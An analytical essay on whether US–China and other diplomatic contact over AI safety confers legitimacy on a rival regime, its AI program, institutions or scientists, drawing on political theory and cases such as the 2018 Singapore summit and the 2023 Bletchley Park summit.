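# Kinds of legitimacy that AI safety engagement could confer on rival states

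## What legitimizing a state means and how contact might do it

AI safety engagement between rival states is deliberate contact about the dangers of artificial intelligence, including accidents, misuse, and systems that escape their operators' control. It ranges from summits of national leaders to papers co-written by scientists from both countries. Most of the argument about it concerns the United States and China. Supporters say that the two countries face some of the same dangers and would benefit from sharing what they know. Critics answer that such contact gives away know-how, wastes time, or "legitimizes" the Chinese government. The last complaint is the vaguest, and people on both sides tend to argue about it without saying what would count as evidence.

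The charge that meeting a state's leader legitimizes the state is older than AI diplomacy. When Donald Trump shook hands with Kim Jong-un, the North Korean leader, in Singapore in 2018, Elgebeily argued in *Why Trump-Kim handshake is no symbol of peace* that pictures with world leaders give brutal dictators international legitimacy, and that leaders should be slow to pose for them. Abrahamian, in *On “legitimacy”*, responded to the same complaint after a later meeting of the two men. He identified three possible meanings, judged one wrong, one slightly true and one true, and said that the main question was "legitimacy for what audience?" If the critics meant legitimacy among North Koreans, he thought it silly to suppose that an American president could legitimize seventy years of Kim family rule, however proudly state media reported the handshake.

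His question leaves open what is being legitimized. Contact might raise belief in the legitimacy of a regime, its AI program (the state's policies, laboratories, firms and uses of AI), a state-linked institution such as an academy or a national laboratory, or a single scientist. Nobody can check the claim that talks "legitimize China" until the person making it specifies what gains legitimacy and in whose eyes.

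### Belief in a right to rule, and the right itself

*Critical Responsiveness*, an essay in political philosophy, opens with the questions of why people put up with others' power over them and whether they should. Legitimacy in the descriptive sense concerns the first question. It is an audience's belief that a government or body has the right to rule or to act in its role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces this usage to the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that every system of authority rests on such a belief. People may hold it because the order is old, they have faith in the ruler, or they trust the legality of the system. Weber cared about the belief because it makes behavior steadier than self-interest or habit does. Critics of engagement presumably care for the same reason, since a rival government is harder to pressure when its own people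 and its neighbors believe in it.

A government has normative legitimacy if it actually has the right to rule, whatever anyone believes. Philosophers disagree about the test. John Locke's was the consent of the governed, within limits set by natural law. John Rawls asked whether the state can justify its coercive power. Joseph Raz asked whether people act better on the reasons they already have by following an authority's directives than by judging for themselves. None of these tests depends on foreign contact. An American delegation that visits Beijing to discuss testing AI models does not supply the consent of Chinese citizens or justify the state's power to arrest them. If contact legitimizes a state, it must do so by changing people's beliefs about its right to rule.

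The political theorist David Beetham objected that power is legitimate because rulers can justify it in terms of people's beliefs, not because people believe it is legitimate. On his view, contact could still matter, but only where people count foreign respect among the standards by which they judge a government. Some opponents of engagement also make a normative claim, that a democracy should not sit down with a government that jails its critics, even if doing so changes nobody's mind. This is a judgment about how the visitor should behave, so surveys can't settle it. Most of the dispute about AI talks instead depends on a prediction that somebody will think better of somebody else.

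Predictions about belief in legitimacy are hard to check. *A Theory of Elite Influence and Popular Legitimacy* (Dellmuth and Tallberg 2023), which studies international organizations rather than states, describes several ways to measure this belief. Researchers can ask whether people think an institution meets some standard such as fairness, whether they have a lasting approval of it, or whether they are willing to defer to it. Some researchers combine all three. Dellmuth and Tallberg measure confidence, a form of lasting approval, because they want to capture the goodwill that leads people to tolerate decisions they dislike, rather than approval of a particular policy. Similarly, a viewer who is glad that his president met another president at a summit approves of the meeting, but he may be no more willing than before to tolerate a new tax.

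Measurements of legitimacy are less reliable in authoritarian states, because citizens have good reason to hide what they think. *How Do Non-Democratic Regimes Claim Legitimacy?* (Von Soest and Grauvogel, 2015) uses a survey of country experts to study twelve post-Soviet states. About a fifth of the experts who had rated regimes' claims for the survey said they could not determine how much genuine acceptance the regimes had, so the study examines what rulers claim. It covers six kinds of claim, based on ideology, a founding myth, the person of the leader, procedures such as elections, performance, and "international engagement", in which a regime points to its role abroad to justify its rule at home. The study is useful evidence that some governments think foreign contact is worth boasting about, but it doesn't show whether the boasting makes citizens more accepting of their rule.

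### What legitimacy is not

People often say "legitimacy" when they mean status, recognition or reputation, and each of these would need different evidence.

Status is a state's rank among states, as other states acknowledge it. At a workshop whose proceedings appear in the National Academies' *Status, Power, and Reputation* (2018), the political scientist Steven Ward stressed that states depend on others to grant them status, and that one state's gain usually comes at another's expense. Belief in a government's right to rule does not involve this trade-off, since Chinese citizens can come to trust their government more without Americans trusting theirs any less. A permanent seat on the UN Security Council is a clear example of status, and Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, note that membership of the Council hardly responds to short-term changes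 in how others regard a state. MacDonald and Parent, in *The Status of Status in World Politics*, complain that scholars use "status" to mean both standing in a ranking and membership in a club, and that the two can conflict.

Recognition here means a legal or diplomatic act that accepts a state or government as such. (Bartelson, in *Recognition*, counts at least three senses of the word in international theory.) The United States and East Germany both joined the 1963 Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, and President Kennedy told reporters that signing it did not recognize the East German regime, because recognition is a matter of intent. Ker-Lindsay (2015), in *Engagement without recognition*, builds on that principle, arguing that officials can meet a contested state's leaders quite freely as long as their government says it has not recognized that state. Washington has recognized the People's Republic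 of China since 1979, so an AI dialogue cannot confer recognition on it.

An actor's reputation is what observers believe about how it tends to behave, based on its past behavior. A state that honors its arms treaties earns a reputation for keeping its word, possibly even among people who think its rulers have no right to rule.

A meeting can affect one of these without affecting another. In 2004, US Secretary of State Colin Powell met the Turkish Cypriot leader Mehmet Ali Talat at the UN, soon after Turkish Cypriots voted for a UN plan to reunify the island and Greek Cypriots voted against it. The government of Cyprus protested that the meeting raised the Turkish Cypriots' status, but according to Ker-Lindsay, nobody took it for recognition.

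### Forms of engagement

A leaders' summit is the highest level of contact, with two people speaking for their states in front of cameras. The next level is official dialogue, or Track I, in which officials speak for their governments, usually behind closed doors and with a public announcement before or after. The AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is an example. Unofficial dialogue, or Track II, brings together scientists, scholars and former officials who speak only for themselves. In an institutional partnership, a university, academy or laboratory agrees to share staff, data or tests with a counterpart. How official the partnership is depends on how closely the state controls the counterpart. A joint paper involves a handful of named people and usually reaches a few hundred readers who know the subject.

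Less official contact is usually less visible, but there are exceptions. Officials sometimes meet in secret, and a statement that scientists sign at an unofficial dialogue can reach the front pages if the signatories are famous enough. The host state can also publicize a seminar afterward by having its broadcaster put a visiting professor on the evening news. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that North Korea's state news agency called one Kim summit after another "historic", and that ordinary audiences follow the public spectacle rather than the closed-door negotiation.

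Diplomats can make contact look less official. According to Ker-Lindsay, they usually avoid titles such as "president" and stay out of palaces and ministries. In 2009, for example, British members of parliament met the Turkish Cypriot "prime minister" at his party's headquarters. The organizers of an AI safety workshop could likewise meet in a hotel instead of a ministry, or use name cards without ranks.

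### Who might think better of what

Dellmuth and Tallberg use "audience" to mean the group whose beliefs count when someone assesses legitimacy. *Whose legitimacy beliefs count?*, a study of global governance bodies, examines which groups such bodies try to convince and which they overlook. One could ask the same about a government that publicizes its AI talks. The table pairs each of five audiences with each of the four objects. Its entries are imagined effects that would count as legitimation if they happened, and a dash marks a pairing that seems minor or far-fetched.

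| Audience | Regime | AI program | Institution | Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public at home | Viewers see their leader beside a foreign president and think better of his rule | Citizens hear that foreigners praised the state's AI rules and worry less about its AI | — | — |
| Officials at home | Party officials decide that the leader's course is paying off and close ranks | A ministry cites the talks to defend its AI budget | An academy that hosted foreign guests wins a new government role | A minister starts to listen to a researcher whom foreigners take seriously |
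| Foreign governments | A third country drops its reserve about dealing with the regime | A third country copies the state's AI rules or buys its systems | A foreign ministry accepts the academy as its normal counterpart | — |
| Foreign publics | Newspaper readers come to see the regime as an ordinary partner | Readers conclude that the state's AI products are safe | — | — |
| Scientists | — | Researchers treat the state's safety testing as serious work | A university signs an exchange with a laboratory it used to avoid | Colleagues invite and cite a researcher they had not heard of |

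One meeting can have effects in several cells of the table, and those effects may conflict. A researcher who gains access to a minister through foreign colleagues may use it to argue for limits on the state's own AI program. A critic in Washington who dislikes an entry in the "Regime" column may not object to the researcher's influence, or may welcome it.

### From contact to belief

For contact to legitimize anything, five steps must happen in order, and the process can fail at any of them: the contact occurs, an audience hears of it, the audience reads it as approval of a particular object, the audience's belief about that object changes, and someone gains from the change.

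Governments seek out states that already have standing, which makes it hard to tell whether contact adds to that standing. If a country receives more foreign delegations and more respect over the same decade, its economy may explain both, and the delegations may have contributed nothing.

The general public never hears about most quiet contact. People know little about foreign affairs. Dellmuth and Tallberg cite an older finding that, of more than 500 questions on world politics in American surveys, only 14 percent were answered correctly by at least three quarters of respondents. People pay more attention when an issue becomes highly salient or affects everyday life, but few workshops on model testing meet either condition. Where the press is censored, the government decides which foreign visits the public hears about and gives its account first. Hearing about contact isn't quite enough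 to confer status. Dafoe and colleagues explain that a state holds a rank only if others acknowledge it and expect everyone else to acknowledge it too, so status depends heavily on what people see in public. A secret meeting may impress those who attend, but it can do little for a state's rank.

The next step is for others to interpret the contact, and this is probably where the critics' argument is weakest. Talking to someone can signal approval, but it can also signal necessity, curiosity, or fear. At ISSF, a forum for reviews in security studies, a roundtable on Oriana Mastro's book about wartime diplomacy discusses the worry that an enemy will see an offer to talk as a sign of weakness and raise its demands. War is a harsher setting than an AI dialogue, but the point applies to both. A rival government might well benefit from looking like the side that others have to court, but that benefit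 would come from a reputation for strength, without anyone having approved of its right to rule.

Visitors also can't control how others interpret their visits. In May 2014 Joe Biden became the first US vice president in half a century to visit Cyprus, and he crossed to the north to meet the Turkish Cypriot leader. He said on arrival that the United States recognized only one legitimate government on the island. Although this made the legal position clear, many Greek Cypriots were furious, and several of their main parties said that the visit enhanced the status of the north. But these critics already feared that outcome, and we can't infer from their anger whether anyone else, in Turkey or Germany or the north itself, came to think more highly of the Turkish Cypriot administration.

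Most people, if they hear of a meeting at all, judge it by what someone they trust says about it. Dellmuth and Tallberg argue that citizens who lack information use the words of political elites as a shortcut. The elites' influence depends on their credibility, how divided they are, the tone and object of the message, and the listener's existing knowledge and beliefs. The theory concerns bodies such as the UN, so applying it to a rival state's government is a guess, though a reasonable one. If it does apply, critics of engagement could contribute to the effect they object to. When a senator announces that a workshop has legitimized Beijing, some listeners who would have thought nothing of the workshop may now think it meant approval.

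For contact to legitimize a state, the approval it conveys must also extend to the regime. A joint paper on how to test language models shows, at most, that its authors found each other competent. To read it as approval of the regime, a reader must extend that judgment from the scientist to her institute, then to the state's AI program, and then to the people who run the country. State media have a motive to extend it that far, but a specialist who knows the co-author's work does not.

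Even if the audience reads the contact as approval of the government, their belief in its legitimacy may not change. Loyal supporters have little room to become more loyal, and someone whose brother is in prison is unlikely to reconsider because of a photograph. People in between may change their minds for a week and then change back. Where citizens guard their answers, a rise in stated support after a summit could mean that people believe more, or only that they have noticed what the authorities now want to hear.

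The last step is to identify who benefits and how. Von Soest and Grauvogel suggest that strong claims to legitimacy can help an authoritarian regime in three ways: they hold the ruling elite together, limit what opponents can safely criticize, and make the regime more likely to influence the wider public's views. These mechanisms are plausible for legitimacy claims in general, but no evidence specific to AI diplomacy supports them. The case that a state benefits from higher status is weaker still. Ward told the workshop that scholars assume other states defer to high-status states, but that no evidence shows they do.

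### A worked example with invented numbers

The steps multiply, so a small share at any of them shrinks the result. Let *h* be the share of an audience that hears of the contact, *r* the share of those hearers who read it as approval of the government, and *d* the rise in support, in points on a 100-point scale, among people who read it that way. The average change across the whole audience is

*h* × *r* × *d*.

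The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose scientists at an unofficial dialogue issue a statement and 2% of the rival state's public hears of it. Of those, 30% take it as approval of their government, and their support for the government rises by 1 point. Average support then rises by 0.02 × 0.30 × 1 = 0.006 points, too little for any survey to detect. If a foreign president makes a state visit instead and 80% of the public hears of it, with the other two numbers unchanged, average support rises by 0.80 × 0.30 × 1 = 0.24 points, forty times as much. To match that, the scientists' statement would have to raise support by 40 points among the people who took it as approval.

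Holding *r* and *d* constant favors the small meeting's critics. People are more likely to see approval in a president attending a banquet than in a professor attending a workshop, so the real gap between the two events' effects may be wider. The formula also leaves out people whose support falls. If a further 10% of those who hear of the state visit see it as a humiliation and lower their support by a point, the net rise falls to 0.80 × (0.30 − 0.10) × 1 = 0.16.

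However, a national average can hide a larger effect on officials. Suppose that 300 officials deal with AI policy in the rival state and all of them hear of the unofficial meeting. If they interpret it as the public does and the same 1-point effect applies, support among them rises by 0.30 points, fifty times the figure for the public. These officials also write the budgets and regulations. A tiny effect on the public therefore doesn't show that unofficial dialogue confers no legitimacy, and anyone who wants to show that has to look at officials separately.

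### Compared with what?

The example compares contact with nothing happening, but states rarely face that choice. Once an invitation has been made or is widely expected, people notice and interpret a decision to refuse contact. When Britain drew up the guest list for the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, it could either invite China or visibly leave it out. The effect of contact on legitimacy is therefore the difference between what people believe after contact and what they would have believed after a refusal.

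Refusal can raise or lower belief in a state's legitimacy. Foreign governments may take it as a mark of disapproval and keep their own distance, which is what advocates of isolation hope for. Inside the rival state, the official press can present a snub as proof of foreign hostility, and some people will rally to their government. To use invented numbers again, if 60% of the public hears that a foreign president has refused to come, and 20% of those take offense and support their government by 1 point more, refusal raises average support by 0.12 points. The 0.24 points attributed to the state visit is then twice its true effect, because visiting raises support by only 0.12 points more than refusing does. If 40% took offense instead, refusal would also raise support by 0.24 points, and domestic support would be the same whether the president visited or refused.

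The correction hardly matters for unofficial contact, since almost nobody learns that a professor declined a workshop. It matters most for summits and official dialogues, and how much depends on what people had come to expect. Cancelling a dialogue that two governments have held every spring is news in a way that another year without talks is not when they have never talked about AI. This partly supports the critics, because stopping is more conspicuous once a visible series of meetings has started. A government that wants to remain free to stay silent therefore has some reason not to begin.

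Refusing contact has drawbacks unrelated to any government's right to rule. Maller (2010), in *Diplomacy Derailed*, argues that when the United States cuts diplomatic contact, it loses information about the other state, a channel for communicating with it, and some influence over it, and that the break may even make economic sanctions less effective. A government deciding whether to talk has to weigh these drawbacks, but they don't affect how much legitimacy talking would confer, so listing them doesn't answer the charge that engagement legitimizes Beijing.

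## Whether engagement legitimizes the regime as a whole

Critics who say that talks legitimize a rival state usually mean its government as a whole. Their stronger argument is that a democracy which agrees to talk shows everyone else that a government can commit grave abuses and still have democracies deal with it. Other states then have less reason to shun the rival government, and it suffers less for its abuses. Few of these critics hold the weaker view that a meeting makes onlookers admire that government.

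David Rivkin, a lawyer who had served under the first President Bush, made this argument about Syria and Iran. The Iraq Study Group, a panel reviewing the Iraq war, had recommended in 2006 that Washington talk to both. The National Interest's *To Engage or Not to Engage* reports Rivkin's debate with Ian Bremmer, president of the consultancy Eurasia Group. UN investigators suspected several Syrians close to Bashar al-Assad's regime of murdering Rafik Hariri, a former Lebanese prime minister. Rivkin said that if Washington opened talks with Syria, it would tell the world that assassination was not "sufficiently odious enough" to rule out relations with a superpower. He expected talks with Iran to do more concrete damage by undercutting the American effort to get sanctions through the UN Security Council.

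For Rivkin's argument to hold, other governments only have to conclude that punishing Assad is no longer the common policy. Nobody has to approve of him. That makes the claim more plausible than one about admiration, and easier to check, since researchers can count the governments that relax sanctions or send their ambassadors back.

Michael Rubin, a former Pentagon official at the American Enterprise Institute, makes a broader case against engaging rogue regimes in *Dancing with the Devil* (2014). According to Middle East Quarterly's review, he argues that talks give hostile regimes "undeserved legitimacy" and often money, while diplomats tell themselves that even fruitless talks teach them something about an adversary. His cases include Qaddafi's Libya, the Taliban, Iran, North Korea and the Palestine Liberation Organization, though he allows that engagement with some rogues might succeed.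 The reviewer admired the book but wanted more on Nixon's diplomacy with China and Reagan's with the Soviet Union. Those cases are the closest to AI talks with Beijing, so Rubin's evidence is thinnest on the kind of engagement most relevant here.

Bremmer called worries about legitimacy "foolish". In his view, the governments that care about American approval mostly share American values already, and hostile rulers can use isolation to strengthen their authority at home. He cited China as a success for engagement, but said Washington began to treat Beijing with respect only after China had "beaten around" the United States. If he was right, official visits to Beijing reflected China's standing more than they raised it.

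### The invitation to Bletchley Park

The same dispute arose in AI policy in October 2023, when Britain was preparing to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) explains why inviting China looked inconsistent. The government had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge", had kept the Chinese company Huawei out of the country's 5G networks, and had joined its allies in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers for a worldwide attack on Microsoft's email software. The case for inviting China was that it was among the leading countries in AI and had already written detailed rules for it, and that Britain wanted to lead on governing the technology.

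A week before the summit Liz Truss, who had been prime minister for 49 days the previous autumn, wrote to her successor Rishi Sunak and asked him to withdraw China's invitation. City AM's *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes her as "deeply disturbed" that ministers meant to welcome representatives of a state that had "used and abused technology to aid its oppression of millions". This part of her letter concerns legitimacy and resembles Rivkin's argument about Syria. According to Chatham House, she also urged Sunak to work with allies instead of "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy".

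Her other reasons concern security and China's reputation for keeping its word. She wrote that Beijing sees AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She was making a security argument, though the words about state control sound like a judgment on how China governs. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* prints her next sentence, in which she said that such concerns had helped persuade ministers to strip Huawei's equipment from the 5G networks. Removing a supplier protects a network, whatever one thinks of the supplier's government. Truss also wrote that "no reasonable person" expected China to abide by anything agreed at such a summit, given its attitude to international law.

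Each of these objections would need a different remedy. Inspections might meet the objection about trust, and organizers could meet the security objection by keeping sensitive material away from Chinese delegates. Only withdrawing the invitation or making it much less welcoming could address the objection about oppression. Truss made that objection as a matter of principle. In the passages City AM quotes, she doesn't predict that anyone will think better of the Chinese government because its officials came to Buckinghamshire.

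*Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports that other Conservatives also disagreed about what was wrong with the invitation. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said that the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". He was worried about Britain's reputation rather than China's legitimacy. Bob Seely, who had pushed for a tougher policy on Beijing, thought the invitation was "broadly good news", although he saw a risk that China would find out what everyone else was doing and then go its own way.

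In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" unless Britain at least tried to engage all the leading AI powers. He conceded that this might not have been the easy thing to do. He publicly defended the invitation to China as useful because of its strength in AI, but he didn't mention repression there, so he left Truss's complaint about oppression unanswered.

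Britain also limited China's part in the event. According to Forrest and Devlin, Chinese officials were to attend the first day and "like-minded" countries were to meet on the second. On 1 November Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke on the same stage as the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. China joined the United States, the European Union and 26 other countries in the Bletchley Declaration, promising a common approach to identifying AI risks. The next day Sunak announced an agreement on testing new models before their release, to which China was not a party.

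Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that Wu also attended the second day, as his ministry disclosed on 3 November. Britain had left him off its list of participants, and he did not appear in the official handshakes or the family photograph. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said beforehand that it "might not be appropriate" for China to join some sessions. Reuters mentions other possible reasons for keeping Wu out of view. Britain may have wanted to show a united front when China did not back the testing agreement, or protocol may have excluded him because he was junior to the other guests. His absence from the photograph therefore doesn't prove that Britain was trying to withhold approval. The organizers of the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, again invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*.

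Whatever the motive, Britain let Wu take part while keeping him out of the pictures. That partly answers an objection about legitimacy. It doesn't address the objection about trust, and if ministers discussed anything sensitive on the second day, Wu's presence made the security problem worse. The arrangement also didn't keep China out of the news. A journalist asked Sunak at the closing press conference why he had excluded China, and a day later Beijing itself announced that it had attended.

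Nobody seems to have measured whether any audience thought better of the Chinese government after the Bletchley summit. The effect in Britain was probably tiny, since Gill judged in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that voters were unlikely to notice even the summit's successes.

### Why the law of recognition does not settle it

Defenders of contact sometimes answer the charge with Ker-Lindsay's point that contact is not recognition unless a government intends it to be. The exceptions are steps such as opening an embassy or appointing an ambassador, which amount to recognition in themselves. He relies on the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, who wrote in the 1940s that "questionable inferences from conduct" cannot replace intention.

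In practice, this rule lets governments have a lot of contact with authorities they don't recognize. Greece does not recognize Kosovo, yet in 2013 the Greek foreign minister received Kosovo's foreign minister at the ministry in Athens and used his full title. Foreign officials generally avoid the Turkish Cypriot "minister of agriculture", but they meet Turkish Cypriot officials, sometimes regularly, to discuss organized crime and terrorism. Those meetings are a good parallel for AI safety talks because a common danger gives both sides a reason to meet that doesn't depend on either one's claim to govern.

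Meetings of many states cause more difficulty, because attendance suggests that everyone present represents a state. When Poland invited Kosovo to a 2011 summit with Barack Obama, the presidents of Romania and Slovakia at first refused to come. They changed their minds after assurances that no flags would be displayed and no communiqué signed. Meetings with China don't need such precautions. According to Hansard, a British minister told Parliament that Britain had given the Chinese People's Government full legal recognition in January 1950.

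Onlookers may still see engagement as approval. Intent decides the legal question because the law lets each government say what it has recognized, but no government can decide what onlookers think. In 2014, for example, the Cypriot government warned EU ambassadors who had lunched with the Turkish Cypriot foreign minister that their contacts must not "legitimise the breakaway state", although none of their countries recognized it.

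Britain had the same problem with its own voters. In 1949, discussing whether to recognize Communist China, Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that countries have diplomatic relations "not to confer a compliment, but to secure a convenience" (International Churchill Society, 2013). Three decades later Lord Carrington, the foreign secretary, admitted that such explanations had not worked. Until then Britain had formally announced its recognition of new governments that seized power. Carrington said that people had taken these announcements as "implying approval", and that it was no use calling recognition a neutral formality when a new regime had violated human rights (Hansard, 1980). Britain therefore stopped recognizing governments and now recognizes only states.

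Carrington's statement is good evidence that disclaimers can fail, but weaker evidence about contact in general, because it records a minister's impression of public opinion and concerns a formal act whose name suggests acceptance. The name of a workshop on model testing doesn't suggest acceptance.

### What Kim Jong-un gained in Singapore

Critics of engagement most readily cite the 2018 meeting between Donald Trump and Kim Jong-un. According to *Singapore Sham* (Mathews, 2018), Kim gained a meeting with a sitting American president, which Pyongyang had sought for decades, and appeared as his equal, with flags and a solemn handshake in front of a world audience. Trump praised Kim as "very talented" and made light of his human rights record, saying that North Korea was "rough" but that many other places were too. He also suspended military exercises with South Korea and suggested he might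 invite Kim to the White House. Mathews concluded that this legitimized Kim and his regime, and that the "seal of US approval" would weaken or destroy international support for sanctions.

She described the same mechanism as Rivkin, in which one power's friendliness makes others feel free to relax. But she published less than two months after the summit, so her claim about sanctions was a forecast, and she offered no evidence of what people in other countries had come to think of Kim. She thought talking was better than trading threats of war, but objected that Trump had given so much away and got nothing for it.

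Chatham House's *Meeting With North Korea Is a Win for America* (2018), published five days before the Singapore summit, takes the opposite view. It argues that a government cannot control how an adversary portrays diplomacy, and that a democracy cripples itself if it lets a dictatorship's propaganda set its priorities. In its view, diplomacy acknowledges who has the power to deliver what you want, and confers no legitimacy if the parties conduct it in a "straightforward and unceremonious manner". The summit plainly failed to meet this demanding condition. The article also criticizes Trump for raising expectations and for assuming that North Korea's leaders meant well. The two articles agree more than their titles suggest, since both hold that the manner of a meeting matters.

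State media can use any visit, or a refusal to visit, as propaganda, so fear of their coverage can't be a reason to avoid all contact. But a visitor still decides how much material to give them. North Korean state media can make more of an American president praising the leader on camera than of an official reading out a statement and going home.

The history behind the summit also counts against Bremmer's view that hostile governments don't care for American approval. Chatham House says that a North Korean marshal, Jo Myong Rok, visited the White House near the end of Bill Clinton's presidency and pleaded with him to visit Pyongyang, saying he needed "to take back a positive answer". Beijing cared about Bletchley as well. In September 2023, before the guest list was settled, China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) complained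 about the idea of a partial invitation. This doesn't show that Beijing wanted legitimacy, because a government that wanted a say in AI rules would have complained too.

AI safety talks with China differ from the Singapore summit in several ways.

| | Singapore, 2018 | Bletchley Park, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's position | Isolated, and new to meetings with US presidents | Embassies almost everywhere, and British recognition since 1950 |
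| Who met | Two leaders | A vice minister among delegates from 28 countries |
| Subject | North Korea's own weapons | Dangers of a technology that many countries develop |
| Display | Flags, a walk and a handshake | A speech on the first day, and no place in the second day's photograph |
| Words about the rival | Warm praise from the president | A defense of the invitation as necessary |

The most important difference is probably that North Korea was more isolated than China. A first meeting with an American president changed what Kim could claim about his place in the world. China already had wide diplomatic support. On 17 October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, Pakistan read out a statement at the UN on behalf of 72 countries that backed Beijing over Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Tibet, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on Friendly Countries'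 Joint Statement* (2023). A critic could reasonably answer that these were friendly governments, and that an invitation from a democracy is worth more because it is harder to get. But democracies had been sending ministers to Beijing for decades, and Britain's own foreign secretary had visited in August.

The difference in rank is less dependable. China sent a vice minister to the Bletchley summit, but when presidents discuss AI themselves, their meetings include handshakes and flags. A leaders' summit with China on AI would resemble the 2018 Singapore summit between Trump and Kim Jong Un in its ceremony, though China, unlike North Korea, is far from isolated.

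### From discussing a risk to approving of a government

The more readily Britain would discuss AI risks with a government it disapproved of, the less news of such talks with China should raise an onlooker's belief that Britain approves of the way China is governed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she starts out thinking approval and disapproval equally likely, and believes Britain would talk to a leading AI power 90% of the time if it approved of the government and 80% of the time if it didn't. News of the talks should then raise her estimate of approval from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80), or about 53%. If she believed instead that Britain would talk to governments it disapproved of only 10% of the time, the news should raise her estimate to 90%.

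This explains why Rivkin had a better case about Syria than Truss had about China. Washington was refusing to talk to Syria as a punishment, so onlookers would have learned something from a decision to start talking. Britain routinely traded and negotiated with China, and Sunak had said publicly that he was inviting countries because they led in AI. An onlooker who believed him would learn that Britain rated China's AI highly, which might improve the reputation of China's AI program, but would learn almost nothing about what Britain thought of one-party rule.

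Rivkin concluded only that, by inviting China, Britain showed that abuses in Xinjiang were no bar to attending its summit. Onlookers would be right to conclude the same, but this falls short of approval and was already known. Critics could reply that a taboo weakens unless countries maintain it, and that every ordinary meeting makes the next one easier. That may be true, but an AI workshop is one contact among thousands, and anyone who objects to it on these grounds should object more strongly to trade talks.

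Truss complained that China had used technology to oppress people, so the subject of the meeting overlapped with the abuse. This overlap is probably the best reason to think that AI talks could do more to legitimize a regime than other technical talks do. When a government that uses AI to watch dissidents attends a meeting on AI safety, and nobody there mentions dissidents, onlookers may conclude that the hosts' idea of safety doesn't include them. A meeting about fisheries would not raise this problem. Organizers can reduce the risk by putting state surveillance on the agenda, or by saying plainly that the meeting covers accidents and misuse by criminals and leaves other issues to other forums.

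Ceremony and praise are stronger evidence of approval than a meeting alone, because a government may have to meet a rival it disapproves of but seldom has to give a banquet or call the other leader talented. Silence about abuses is harder to interpret. Engineers at a testing workshop don't normally discuss political prisoners, so their silence is weak evidence of approval. The evidence is stronger when a prime minister who used to raise such cases stops doing so once talks begin. Rights campaigners also seem to think it matters whether leaders speak up. Moscogiuri, of Amnesty International UK, and the heads of other groups asked a British prime minister who was about to visit China to use the trip to call for the release of jailed activists.

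Open criticism weakens the inference, and Britain's experience in 2023 suggests that it need not end contact. The UK government's *Joint statement on human rights violations in Xinjiang* (2023), delivered at the UN on 18 October, urged China to end its violations there. Fifty other countries joined the statement (Foreign Office, 2023), although Fiji soon withdrew. China's ambassador in London condemned Britain's move the next day (Chinese Embassy in the UK, 2023), but Wu still flew to Britain two weeks later. This is only one case, and China had its own reasons to attend. The criticism also came from a diplomat in New York, while the invitation came from the prime minister in London, so many people who heard of one would have missed the other. Sunak could have reached both audiences by including the criticism in the speech that defended the invitation.

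Observers are also less likely to read engagement as approval when the guest list is long, the delegation is junior and a public rule determines who gets invited. Hosts can't take these measures too far, because the guest may stay away. China had accepted the invitation to Bletchley, but two days before the summit Chatham House noted that Beijing seemed to be keeping open the option of a late withdrawal.

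## Whether engagement legitimizes the state's AI program

The main thing onlookers could learn from the Bletchley Park invitation was that Britain took Chinese AI seriously. Someone who dislikes the Chinese government may still conclude that Chinese laboratories test their models responsibly, or that China's chatbot rules are real safety rules. Approval of an AI program is easier to act on than approval of a regime, because a company choosing between an American and a Chinese model, or a ministry looking for AI rules to copy, cares more about whether the program is sound than about who has the right to rule China.

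Some prominent outsiders already think well of the program. In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that Clark had noticed that tests by Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, closely resembled American and British ones in the risks they covered and the methods they used. This resemblance is decent evidence about one laboratory, but not about China's regulators, its other developers or the police forces that use AI.

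### Presence, commitment and certification

Contact can convey that a state's people attended (presence), that its officials or companies signed something (commitment), or that an independent party checked the program and found it met a standard (certification).

A state's attendance at an AI safety meeting shows only that the organizers thought its AI program important enough to include and that the state was willing to send someone. It doesn't show that the program is well run, since a dangerous program is, if anything, a better reason for an invitation than a safe one.

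Outsiders can hold a signer to its commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Chinese AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, reports that they promised to fund safety teams, test their models by trying to provoke bad behavior (red teaming), and let outsiders oversee more of their work. A government think tank asked them to report on their progress by the following March, but nothing bound them to comply.

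Signatures have so far been a poor guide to what companies do. Some Chinese companies also signed the commitments that AI developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but in October 2025 Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of these companies had fulfilled them and that compliance was patchy worldwide. A reader's comment below their article says that DeepSeek and other companies disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out the December promises. If so, they did more than sign, but a company's account of its own work isn't an independent check.

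The closest thing to certification came from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which published a method for managing severe risks and the results of tests on Chinese and foreign models. The results cover only certain models and risks, and one of the two testers is part of the program that an outsider would want to assess. The laboratory also used Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the British government had tested the models, but it had only written the software.

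| | What an onlooker can fairly conclude | What would need more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The organizers thought the program mattered, and the state agreed to come | The state accepts what others said at the meeting |
| Commitment | The signer made a public promise | The signer has kept the promise |
| Certification | The tested model or facility met a stated standard on a stated date | Other models, or the state's rules as a whole, are safe |

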